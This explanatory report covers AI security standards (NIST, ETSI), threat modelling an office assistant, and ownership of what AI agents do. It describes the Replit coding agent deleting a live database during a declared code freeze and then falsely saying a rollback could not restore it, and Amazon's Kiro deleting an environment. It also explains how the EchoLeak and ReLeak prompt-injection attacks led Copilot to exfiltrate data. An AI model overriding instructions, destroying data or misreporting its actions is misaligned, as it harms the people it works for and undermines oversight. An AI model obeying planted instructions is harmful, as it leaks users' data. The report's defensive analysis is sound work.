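The US standards institute, NIST, took a different approach. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) base their preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596), on NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, which lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve. They assume that an organisation already has such a programme and add advice on AI where they see a need.

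The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It gives each outcome a separate priority in each of these areas: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational", which Megas and colleagues stress does not mean low. Where AI changes nothing, they write that standard cybersecurity practices apply. For securing AI systems, they write this for 17 of the 31 outcomes in the four categories closest to ETSI's duties:

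| Category | Outcomes | Standard practices apply | What the other entries add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | 4 | 2 | Decide who is accountable for autonomous systems; teach staff the model's limits |
| Assets | 7 | 3 | Track AI network traffic separately; record where data came from; create new classifications for AI |
| Risk assessment | 10 | 5 | Include malicious inputs and models that can run code; test even small changes |
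| Suppliers | 10 | 7 | Check the origin of data as carefully as that of software |

(A few of the 17 have a line of general advice about AI elsewhere in the draft.)

The draft comes closer than ETSI to requiring an owner, because its general advice is to make a human responsible for an AI system's actions. However, the outcome on roles has priority 3 for securing AI systems and priority 1 for AI used in cyber defence. Naming someone to answer for automatic blocking does not seem more urgent than naming someone to answer for automatic refunds. Megas and colleagues call their priorities subjective and expect organisations to adjust them, and the shop should raise this one.

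According to the asset entries, AI inside purchased products can be hard to spot. The draft's fullest list of what to record covers models, APIs, keys, agents, data, integrations and permissions. It appears only under cyber defence but would suit any AI system. The advice on network traffic is to separate what people, ordinary software and AI tools generate inside the organisation from what comes in from outside. This would make it easier to notice if the support assistant began to contact the payroll server.

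On risk assessment, Megas and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to predict the effect of a small change to a model without making the change and testing the result. They give priority 1 to monitoring a supplier's risks throughout the relationship, although the method is the same as for any other supplier. They also give priority 1 to identifying which business outcomes rely on AI systems and telling the relevant teams, and they advise having backup plans. This is the closest either document comes to treating a model as a critical dependency. ETSI asks organisations to include dependencies in the inventory, but not to identify which services would stop without the model.

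NIST has not finished the Cyber AI Profile. In a post about its January 2026 workshop, NIST reported more than 1,400 comments from the workshop and the public consultation. Participants wanted more examples of agents, but not ones so specific that they would soon be out of date. How to handle accountability remained an open question. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), published in August, also lists governance among the main themes.

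NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. By mid-November the project page had a new title, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, in which SI stands for "Super Intelligence", as in the title of the OCC's framework. The page listed the project as "Reviewing Comments", and NIST had not yet published the next version, the Initial Public Draft. Firms can already use the preliminary draft as a checklist, but they should not write it into contracts, because NIST warns that it may change significantly.

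### Does AI security need requirements of its own?

NIST's approach suggests that AI security fits inside ordinary cybersecurity with some additions. This is practical because the shop can keep one inventory, one security team and one incident procedure, and can treat the assistant's expired key like any other. In its comments on the draft, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, asks for closer alignment with NIST's other frameworks so that companies find the profile easier to adopt, according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs the group.

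The case for separate requirements is that a security team using its usual checklist will miss some problems. The team would probably find a missing password, but it might never think to test whether the assistant follows an instruction planted in a returns document. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes the standard as treating AI as a distinct category of technology, with its own risks from data and model behaviour.

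The two documents are closer in practice than this suggests. ETSI classes AI security as a subset of cybersecurity and expects firms to assess outside components through their existing software processes. Megas and colleagues write that organisations may need new policies for AI systems' permissions and must calculate AI risks differently. A cap on refunds is an ordinary security control, but it also limits the damage from prompt injection. Adding to the existing security programme is therefore usually the better choice, as long as someone runs the tests that only AI systems need.

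NIST's draft describes what one organisation should achieve, while the ETSI standard specifies which party has each duty and whether it is compulsory. The shop could therefore use the draft to extend its own security programme and the ETSI standard to write its questions for the provider. Neither would help much if the shop had no security programme already.

Both documents leave many of the problems that models cause for others to handle. The Center's other group, the Hacking Policy Council, wants NIST to separate security risks from wider concerns such as bias and hallucination (invented answers), because organisations find and fix them in different ways. This separation makes sense for specialists, but when the assistant pays a refund it shouldn't have, nobody knows at first whether a fraudster or an ordinary error caused it. The same owner should therefore receive reports of both security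 problems and ordinary errors.

### Adoption and cost

National bodies have begun to adopt the standard. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), has been valid since 31 December 2025, and the Slovenian edition, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), followed on 6 January 2026. Standards bodies are meeting their obligations by adopting it, so these editions are not evidence of how many firms follow it. The Estonian catalogue links the standard to no EU directive or regulation, so a customer is more likely than the law to require a firm to follow it.

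No figures have turned up for how many firms have adopted the standard or what compliance costs them. The document is free to download, so the cost is mostly staff time. As a rough guess, the shop might need 20 days to build its inventory, threat model, logging and tests. Reviewing changes to settings would take about 9 days a year, and testing two model upgrades another 10, for a first-year total of 39 days. That is less than 1% of working time for a shop with twenty developers who each work 220 days a year, and almost 9% for a two-person business, though the smaller business would probably change its settings less often.

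ETSI lets deployers consider cost when they choose controls for the risks they find. But it does not exempt small firms from keeping an inventory, testing before deployment or publishing a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities.

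## Threat modelling an office assistant after a real attack

ETSI's standard leaves each firm to choose its own threat modelling method. Applying different methods to a real flaw is a good way to compare them. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is especially useful for this because most of the software involved was working normally. Copilot is the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, and it answers employees' questions by searching the email and files they can open. EchoLeak let an outsider extract some of that data by sending an email, without any employee clicking on anything.

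### What happened

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes early repairs in April and a full fix in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 (CVE numbers identify known software flaws), and Aim Labs released its research.

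The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that three days after publication the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, but noted that attackers could automate an attack. The lack of reports from customers is weak evidence that no attack took place, because a victim would have seen no sign of a leak. Microsoft was much better placed than its customers to check.

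The attacker could not use the company's Copilot but could send email to its staff. The attack crossed three trust boundaries, and Microsoft's safeguard at each one failed. First, when an employee asked Copilot a question, its search put the attacker's email into the same input as internal files, and the model treated part of the email as an instruction. Second, the model's answer, which now contained internal data, passed to the program that displayed it. Third, that program automatically sent a request containing the data to an outside server.

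CVSS rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a score of 9.3, or "critical", according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a second score of 7.5, or "high". Both scores describe a remote attack that needs no login and no click. They differ on whether the attack crossed a security boundary and whether it could alter data as well as reveal it. Crossing the boundary raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and a limited ability to alter data raises it further to 9.3. A company that calls in its night staff only for scores above 9 would have done so if it used Microsoft's score, but not if it used the second one.

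Researchers found similar flaws in Copilot after Microsoft's fix. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis published SearchLeak. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the attack needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. On 3 December the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click leaks under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Cato knew of no affected customers.

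The team reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Each flaw therefore stayed open for at least four weeks after Microsoft learned of it. A customer's threat model has to allow for flaws the customer doesn't yet know about.

### Assets, data flows and boundaries

Suppose a construction company that bids for public contracts has 400 office staff who use an assistant like Copilot. A first list of assets would include bid prices, personnel files, mailboxes, employees' logins and the assistant itself, which the estimators rely on before a deadline.

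The next step is to follow the data. Engineers usually draw a diagram, but a list in words works too:

1. A subcontractor's email arrives in an estimator's mailbox.
2. The estimator asks the assistant a question.
3. Search software looks through the mailbox and shared files, using the estimator's permissions, and selects relevant passages.
4. The prompt builder, the software that assembles the model's input, joins the passages to the question and the system prompt.
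5. The model writes an answer, and the office program displays it.
6. The office program may contact other servers, for example to load a picture.
7. The provider and the company each log part of this.

Two of the trust boundaries are easy to see. The email comes from outside the company, and the program that displays the answer can send requests back out. The boundary at the prompt builder is easier to miss because everything that reaches it comes from the company's own systems.

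This mistake is more likely under the common rule that data flows within a zone are secure. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare system into eight zones, treats flows between them as possible attack paths, and assumes that flows within each zone are secure. This is sensible for most software, but it can miss attacks on an assistant that reads email. Suppose the subcontractor's email arrives on Monday and the assistant retrieves it on Thursday. The retrieval happens entirely within the company, so under this rule nobody would examine it, although the email is no more trustworthy than when it arrived. The company should therefore mark boundaries according to who wrote a text as well as where it is stored.

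### Applying STRIDE

STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft developed, covers six kinds of threat. A reviewer takes each component and data flow in turn and asks which of the six could happen there. The construction company might begin with this table:

| Threat | Example | Control | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A thief signs in with an estimator's password | A second login step | Identity team | Try to sign in with the password alone |
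| Tampering | Somebody changes the price list that the assistant searches | Few editors; saved versions | Head of estimating | Try to edit it from an ordinary account |
| Repudiation (denying an action, with no record to settle it) | Nobody can tell which files went into an answer | Logs of questions, sources and outside requests | Security operations | Pick an old answer and trace its sources |
| Information disclosure | An employee's question turns up a salary file shared too widely | Regular permission reviews | Head of personnel | Ask the same question from a junior test account |
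| Denial of service | Huge attachments use up the assistant's quota on bid day | Size limits; ordinary search as a fallback | Engineering owner | Prepare a practice bid without the assistant |
| Elevation of privilege | An ordinary user changes the assistant's settings | Separate administrator accounts | IT manager | Try to change a setting as an ordinary user |

An experienced security team would find most of these threats quickly, because they resemble threats to any office system. The salary file deserves particular attention because an employee could now find it through the assistant without knowing where to look. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* explains that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but old sharing settings often give them access to more than anyone intended.

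Each row needs an owner who can apply the control. The construction company can change permissions but not the provider's prompt builder. For controls on the provider's side, the company's owner should be someone who can ask the provider for evidence and switch the feature off if the answer is poor.

The table is also of little use if nobody opens it. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) surveyed seven people who build software at a small company. The respondents wanted threat modelling to have clear ownership, templates and a link to the system where they already tracked their work. The construction company could turn each row of the table into a ticket with a due date.

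### Why the planted instruction is hard to find

A reviewer who applied STRIDE to EchoLeak one component at a time could easily have passed every component. The mail server delivers a real email from a real sender. The search software opens only files that the employee may read. The prompt builder assembles its input correctly, and the model answers. The attacker does not steal a password or break into a database.

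The reviewer can see the problem only by following the email through all of these components. The outsider who wrote the email has no right to read internal files, but the assistant reads them with the employee's permissions. If the model treats the email as an instruction, the outsider can use those permissions.

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested three threat-modelling methods designed for AI on a system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The method closest to STRIDE did not identify prompt injection in any of the four processes they examined, while the other two found it in all four. None of the three found improper output handling, in which other software accepts a model's output without checking it. Reddy and Gujral identify this as part of the EchoLeak attack, so even the two methods that found prompt injection would have missed part of that attack.

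The study covered only one system, and the researchers themselves decided which findings counted as which threat. The survey participants had read a report on the methods but had not tried them. The study is therefore better evidence that these methods have gaps than that one of them is best.

STRIDE can accommodate prompt injection, but specialists disagree about where it belongs. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) classes it as tampering at the prompt builder. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) treats getting past a model's safeguards as elevation of privilege, and includes planted instructions in that category. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents. The choice of category matters less than how much detail the system diagram shows. A reviewer will probably ask what happens when the model follows instructions from the wrong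 source if the diagram shows the prompt builder as a separate component with an arrow for each source of text, but probably not if it shows only a single box marked "AI assistant".

The construction company can then add a row for this threat. The control is to keep outside email away from the assistant where a leak would do the most harm, and to limit what the program that displays the assistant's answers can contact. The security owner is responsible for it. To test it, a colleague uses an outside account to send a message containing a harmless planted instruction, and the tester checks the assistant's answer and the network log. The tester has to repeat this many times because the model's answers vary.

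Filters alone are a poor control. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz ran 50 attack prompts, three times each, against a chatbot in a sandbox. Cleaning and labelling the retrieved text cut the attacks' success rate from 80% to 15%. At 15%, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would still succeed at least once about 80% of the time.

### Three changes to the method

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) recommend starting from the assets and dividing the work into two phases. The team building the threat model first lists what an attacker could do to each asset, such as read it, change it or add to it. Then, for each known attack, the team lists the abilities an attacker would need and checks whether the attacker could obtain them all.

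For an office assistant, the most useful thing to record is who can add to each asset. An ordinary access table records who can read or change a mailbox. A stranger can do neither, but anyone with an employee's address can add a message. That is enough for the first step of an attack like EchoLeak, which is to add text to something the assistant searches. The attacker must then get the model to follow that text, and must receive data through some outgoing connection.

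When researchers publish another attack, the company can reuse the list of abilities. After ReLeak, for example, it could keep its analysis of incoming email and reconsider only the outgoing connections. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues contrast this with working from a single attack, which means reviewing the whole product again for each new one.

The method still depends on listing threats carefully, as its own example shows. The example is a system that searches company documents, including email. The threats listed for that data are reading and changing it, while adding to it appears only later, at the search index. A team that copied the table could overlook how easily a stranger can add an email.

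They also ask teams to write down what they assume about parts they buy, and why. A developer's reputation or a record of how a model was made might justify some trust. A company buys almost every part of an office assistant. Punto Informatico reports that one ReLeak attack sent data out of the tool where Copilot runs code, although Microsoft's documentation said the tool blocked outgoing traffic. The company should therefore record what would happen if each assumption were false.

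Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, also starts from assets, but counts users' trust and the accuracy of what they read among them. It treats the prompt builder as a security boundary. It also recommends that teams consider harm that involves no attacker, such as when people use an assistant for a job it was not designed for or accept its answers too readily.

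Suppose an estimator asks for the price of steel, and the assistant finds last year's quote of $1,000 a tonne when the current price is $1,200. If the job needs 900 tonnes, the bid is $180,000 too low. STRIDE has no obvious place for this mistake, because there was no attack. The head of estimating could require every price in a bid to link to a current quote. As a test, a colleague could put wrong prices into 20 sample answers and count how many the estimators catch.

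In Help Net Security's *AI isn't one system, and your threat model shouldn't be either*, Naor Penso, security chief at the AI chip company Cerebras, recommends first separating AI systems by what they do, how people use them, how sensitive their data is and how much harm a failure could cause. The construction company would then treat the assistant that helps staff find the holiday policy separately from the one that reads the bid team's mail, even though both are the same product.

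| Approach | What it shows about EchoLeak | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's asset-centred method | A stranger can add text to what the assistant searches | Errors and misuse without an attacker |
| Microsoft's guidance | The prompt builder is a boundary; harm can also come from ordinary use | A way to compare the costs of controls |
| Penso's partition | The bid team's use deserves attention first | The threats themselves |

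The construction company could use all three without much extra work. It might spend an afternoon sorting its AI uses by risk, then list the assets and attackers' abilities for the riskiest ones and ask the staff concerned what they would do with a wrong answer. A full analysis of the holiday-policy assistant can wait, provided it really cannot reach anything sensitive.

### What ATLAS and the OWASP lists are for

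ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US research organisation MITRE, lists the steps attackers take against AI systems and the defences against them. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of ten main risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection first. Both are useful for finding gaps in a threat model, but they don't describe the construction company's assistant, so they can't show which threats apply to it or who should deal with them.

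In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) make the same point about ATLAS, which they call "not an assessment pipeline". To turn it into one, they had to decide which evidence to collect about a system, how to score that evidence and how each score affects each attack.

A catalogue can also mislead a team that applies it to the wrong part of the system. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, turned ATLAS entries into automatic checks for problems such as tampering and hidden malicious code in a model's files. They deliberately left out retrieval and tools. A model could pass every check and still be part of an assistant with a flaw like EchoLeak, which came from how the parts worked together.

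The construction company should build its own threat model first, then go through the catalogues and write down where each threat could occur in its data flows, or why it could not. It should record each entry's name and the catalogue's edition as well as the entry's number, because the numbers can change between editions. Reddy and Gujral use the 2023 OWASP list, in which "sensitive information disclosure" is number 6, but it is number 2 in the later edition that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues use.

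The catalogues also leave out some ordinary failures. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, criticises ATLAS for concentrating on deliberate attacks. He classified 133 publicly reported AI incidents from 2025 and attributed 27% to unreliable outputs. The estimator's wrong steel price would belong in that group.

### Turning one threat into a risk assessment

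The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the construction company expects one serious leak through its assistant every five years, or 0.2 a year, and each would cost $2 million in lost contracts, legal fees and staff time. The expected loss is 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000 a year.

A control that costs $150,000 a year and halves the frequency of leaks would save $200,000 a year, a net benefit of $50,000. But if the true frequency is 0.1 leaks a year, the expected annual loss is only $200,000, so the control saves $100,000 and the company loses $50,000 a year by buying it. The control breaks even at a frequency of 0.15, or about one leak every seven years.

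The company is unlikely to be able to tell from its own experience which of these frequencies is correct. If leaks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of going five years without one is 37% at a frequency of 0.2 per year and 61% at 0.1. The company would need about 20 years without a leak to be 95% confident that the frequency was below 0.15, but no office assistant will stay the same for that long.

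Experience at other companies suggests that 0.2 leaks a year may be far too high for attacks by outsiders. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. At that rate, they would have about 2,000 leaks a year. Even if only one victim in a hundred noticed and reported the leak, there would be around 20 public cases a year, but the reports on EchoLeak and ReLeak name no victims. The figure is more plausible if it also covers employees who find files they should not see. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security firm Zenity, told Fortune that his firm had seen "many cases" of this, according to People Matters, but he did not give a rate.

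Although there are no known victims, a company bidding for a valuable contract may face a much higher risk than the average customer because attackers choose their targets. Attacks could also suddenly become more frequent if criminals automated a new method before Microsoft blocked it.

Public incident lists are of limited help because, as Huwyler points out, vulnerability databases don't record how often AI systems fail. Of the incidents he reviewed, 61% fell under "misuse", but that category includes prompt injection, deepfakes and disinformation, and nobody knows how many systems ran without trouble. Some lists also include flaws that may never have hurt anyone. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an automatically generated entry, describes SearchLeak as directly causing harm, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot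 Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) describes only what attackers could have done.

Huwyler recommends simulating many possible years, with the number and cost of incidents drawn at random from ranges that experts judge plausible. This is better than a single figure because it shows how bad a rare year could be. Suppose nine leaks in ten cost $200,000 and the tenth costs $18.2 million. The average is $2 million, but the company might not survive the tenth. However, the simulation does not test whether the assumed frequency of incidents is right. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring how feasible each attack is instead of estimating how often it will happen. Their scores can show whether a control made an attack harder, but not whether the control was worth $150,000.

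Microsoft goes further and advises against multiplying impact by likelihood in systems used on a massive scale, because a small likelihood can make a severe threat look unimportant. It recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. Scale matters even for the construction company. If 400 employees each ask 20 questions a day for 220 days, the assistant answers 1.76 million questions a year, so a one-in-a-million failure would happen about twice a year.

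Microsoft is right that a rare disaster should stay on the list. But a company with a limited budget still has to choose between controls, and the break-even frequency helps it do so without knowing the exact risk. If removing old sharing links costs $5,000 a year and halves the frequency of leaks, it pays for itself as long as the company would otherwise suffer more than one leak in 200 years, so the company can approve it without settling the argument about 0.1 and 0.2.

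### How much the assistant should be able to read

An office assistant is useful because it can read a great deal. An estimator can ask it to compare what a subcontractor promised with last year's contract and get an answer in seconds. The same access makes a leak possible. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft but makes the assistant less useful.

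If the assistant stops reading outside email, it can no longer answer questions about subcontractors' offers. If it loses access to internal files, it becomes little more than a general chatbot. Blocking its outgoing connections would probably bother staff least, since most can manage without pictures in its answers, but a customer may not know about every connection. The ReLeak attacks sent data out by three different routes, all through the provider's own software.

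The company can keep the assistant more useful by restricting access only where a leak would do the most damage. Suppose staff each lose ten minutes a day when the assistant cannot read outside email, and their time costs $60 an hour. Over 220 working days, the restriction would cost $880,000 for all 400 employees, more than twice the entire expected loss of $400,000. For a bid team of twelve, it would cost only $26,400. If half the expected loss comes from the bid team's data, restricting only that team breaks even at about one leak every 38 years.

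The company can also reduce the risk by removing permissions that staff do not need. If an estimator has accidentally been given access to every personnel file, the assistant has that access too, and so does anyone who manages to plant an instruction in it. The company should not rely entirely on confidentiality labels. People Matters reports that Copilot once summarised emails labelled as confidential despite a policy that should have prevented it. Microsoft says it has fixed the fault.

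Bargury argues that companies cannot keep all sensitive data away from AI agents and should focus on detecting misuse and responding quickly. His firm has a commercial interest in this, but ReLeak supports him in part, because Microsoft's barriers failed in ways that customers could not have predicted. Still, monitoring can only limit the damage once a leak has begun. An alert ten minutes after a competitor reads the bid price comes too late to protect the bid. The construction company should restrict access to the few files whose exposure would do irreversible harm and monitor access to the rest.

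Penso suggests watching for changes in how often a model calls its tools, in what order and with what inputs. If the assistant normally makes three searches to answer a question and suddenly makes 40, someone should look at the log. The cause may be an attack, an unusual question or an update by the provider.

### When to reopen the threat model

A yearly review of the threat model would have missed much of what happened to Copilot in 2026. The company should also review the relevant parts after certain events:

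| Event | What to review |
|---|---|
| The assistant can search a new source | Who can add text to it, and whether they work for the company |
| It gains a tool or a new kind of output | What it can change and where it can send data |
| The provider replaces the model or changes a filter | Tests with harmless planted instructions |
| Researchers publish a flaw in this or a similar product | Whether the same combination of access exists here |
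| A team starts using it for new work | Sensitivity of the data and harm from a wrong answer |
| A merger or reorganisation changes permissions | What a junior test account can now find |
| A leak, a near miss or a false assumption comes to light | Every control that relied on the same assumption |

Some of these reviews will take minutes. When a company reads about a flaw in a feature it has switched off, it can check the setting, record the result and close the ticket. Other reviews need much more work. If the assistant gains the ability to change production systems, the company should start a new threat model, because the existing one was written for an assistant that mainly reads and writes text.

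The owner of the threat model should, if possible, hear about these events before they happen. The purchasing department knows when a contract adds a feature, and the personnel department knows when two teams merge. Both departments could add a short question to their existing forms about whether the change gives the assistant new data or new users. This would probably catch more changes than another annual meeting.

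## Who owns what an agent does: a deleted database and a proposed scheme

An assistant that only reads data can leak it, but an agent that can change live systems can also destroy it. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything. Somebody has to decide what such an agent may access or change, notice when it goes wrong and stop it. In all but the smallest companies, several teams could plausibly do each of these jobs.

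### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using an AI agent to build an app for its members. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes a system, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. But the agent's credentials still let it delete live data. Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live use, which SaaStr admits it had never imagined. The freeze was only text in a prompt, so it could not block the command as an account without permission to delete would have.

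When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent's replies admitted to unauthorised commands and to "panicking" when queries came back empty, Fortune (2025) reported. These replies are poor evidence of the cause, because a model composes an explanation of its own behaviour in the same way as any other text. One of them was plainly false. It stated that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, in which he reported that the rollback had worked after all. (Fortune writes that he recovered the data "manually", which fits if he started the rollback himself.)

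Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback covers database changes, as The Stack pointed out, so Lemkin could have found this without asking the agent. An organisation should keep its recovery steps where the on-call engineer can read them, and test them before an emergency.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to CPO Magazine. Within 72 hours he announced separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks, and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed these steps but noted that a planning mode does not enforce a freeze. On 20 July the agent had broken another freeze, seconds after Lemkin complained online that nobody could enforce one.

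According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, though for most apps it can read a copy. When a user publishes a new version, Replit warns of changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. But a user who renames a column and does not confirm the new name when asked during publishing still loses the data in that column.

The ban also seems to cover only the database that Replit manages. If an app uses an outside database, the customer would have to restrict the credentials they added for it. Some copied apps shared a database with the original app until Replit shut these databases down on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin lost his data.

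### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

A much larger company had a similar accident five months later. In February 2026 the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that engineers at AWS had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was out for 13 hours. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter.

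Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. A misconfigured role had given the engineer broader permissions than expected, and the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

The two accounts agree on most of what an owner needs to know. The agent worked with the engineer's permissions, which were too broad. The Financial Times adds that nobody had to give the second approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

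They differ over what to blame. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, so narrower permissions would have helped either way. But that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to delete it. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but the report gives no figures, and Amazon has a reason to prefer this answer because it sells such a tool.

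The accounts also seem to conflict over an earlier outage, which three employees linked to another Amazon tool. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" entirely false. Both statements can be true if the earlier incident affected only systems inside the company.

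According to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them. This makes the engineer who starts an agent clearly answerable for what it does. But it also gives the agent all of the engineer's access, when the task might need only a fraction of it. An agent should have its own account, with a named person responsible for it.

### Answering to people outside the company

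People inside a company can argue about whether a failure was the tool's fault or the user's, but a customer should not have to care. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot had invented a refund policy. According to Iyer's *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable.

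The tribunal handles small claims and its decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning is hard to fault. If the online shop's assistant promises a refund, the customer cannot know whether the promise came from the model, the prompt or an old document, all of which the shop chose. The ruling settles who pays the customer but leaves open who at the airline should have caught the error.

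Responsibility also has to be divided between the company that builds an AI system and the one that uses it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should address each of 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. Developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Users and the affected public received at most moderate ratings, although the experts considered them the most vulnerable.

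Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe harms, deployers would act too late or do too little. That is reasonable for the catastrophes they asked about, which involve more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It is much less convincing for a wrong refund or a deleted database, where the deployer's own cap or backup may be the best protection.

Their definition of responsibility is more useful here than their ratings. It combines obligation (who should take the lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). In Lemkin's case, only Replit could separate the databases for all its customers, and its design exposed the live data. Lemkin could have kept a copy elsewhere, or used invented records until he knew where the real ones would be stored. The developer of the underlying model might make it follow instructions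 more reliably, but could not know which database was live. By this definition, Replit was mostly responsible and SaaStr was partly responsible.

The experts agreed less about who was moderately responsible than about who was primarily responsible, so the study is of limited help to two companies that share the work. Those companies need a contract that lists who does what.

### Four ways to arrange ownership inside a company

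The deployer then has to divide its share among its staff. Suppose the online shop has grown to thirty product teams. Its support assistant pays refunds, and its developers use a coding agent.

**The product team owns everything.** The support team knows what a correct refund looks like, suffers first when the assistant fails, and can correct a prompt the same afternoon without asking for approval. No other arrangement puts so much of the knowledge and so many of the consequences in one team. But a team with a deadline also decides how much access its own agent needs, and broad access is the quickest way to get the agent working.

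**Central security owns AI risk.** A security team sees systems across the company, so it can notice that the assistant and the warehouse software share a key. It also has no sales target, which gives it some of the independence that bank regulators want from the people who challenge a model. This arrangement works best when a failure would hurt people outside the team that caused it, as a leak of customer data would. But security staff cannot easily judge whether the assistant applies the word "unused" in the returns policy correctly. Other teams also have to wait for their decisions. If thirty teams each need two decisions a week and each decision takes an hour, three security engineers will spend half their time on them.

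**A platform team runs the models, with security engineers attached.** This team builds the gateway, the agents' accounts, the logs and the backups once, and every product team gets them. People who know little about security benefit most. Replit's separate databases, for example, protect customers who have never heard of a production database. But a bad default spreads just as widely, as Replit's single database did. The platform team also can't judge whether a refund is correct.

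Engineering and security own the system jointly, with engineering deciding how the service behaves and security deciding what it can reach. Each decision goes to the people who know most about it, and neither group can trade away the other's concern to meet its own target. The drawbacks are more coordination and a risk that each side assumes the other is watching the system.

A two-person business can ignore all this, because the same person will hold every role. For the larger shop, joint ownership is probably best for agents that handle money or live data, preferably on a shared platform. The product team can own the newsletter tool alone.

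### Splitting the decisions

The shop might divide the decisions about its support assistant like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Who else takes part | If they disagree or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data, tools and credentials | Security owner | Engineering owner explains the need | No new access |
| Prompt changes | Engineering owner | Security owner, if the change affects money, data or tools | The old prompt stays |
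| Model updates | Engineering owner, after testing | Security owner tests planted instructions and can block the update | The pinned version stays until its shutdown date |
| Shutdown | Either owner, or the on-call engineer, alone | The others hear about it afterwards | The assistant goes off and the fallback starts |
| Incident lead | On-call engineer, until the security owner takes over a suspected attack or leak | Head of support deals with customers | The on-call engineer keeps the lead |

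One person can stop the assistant, but both owners should have to agree to restart it after an incident, because a mistaken restart may repeat whatever went wrong. A mistaken shutdown only makes the shop's queue longer for an hour or so.

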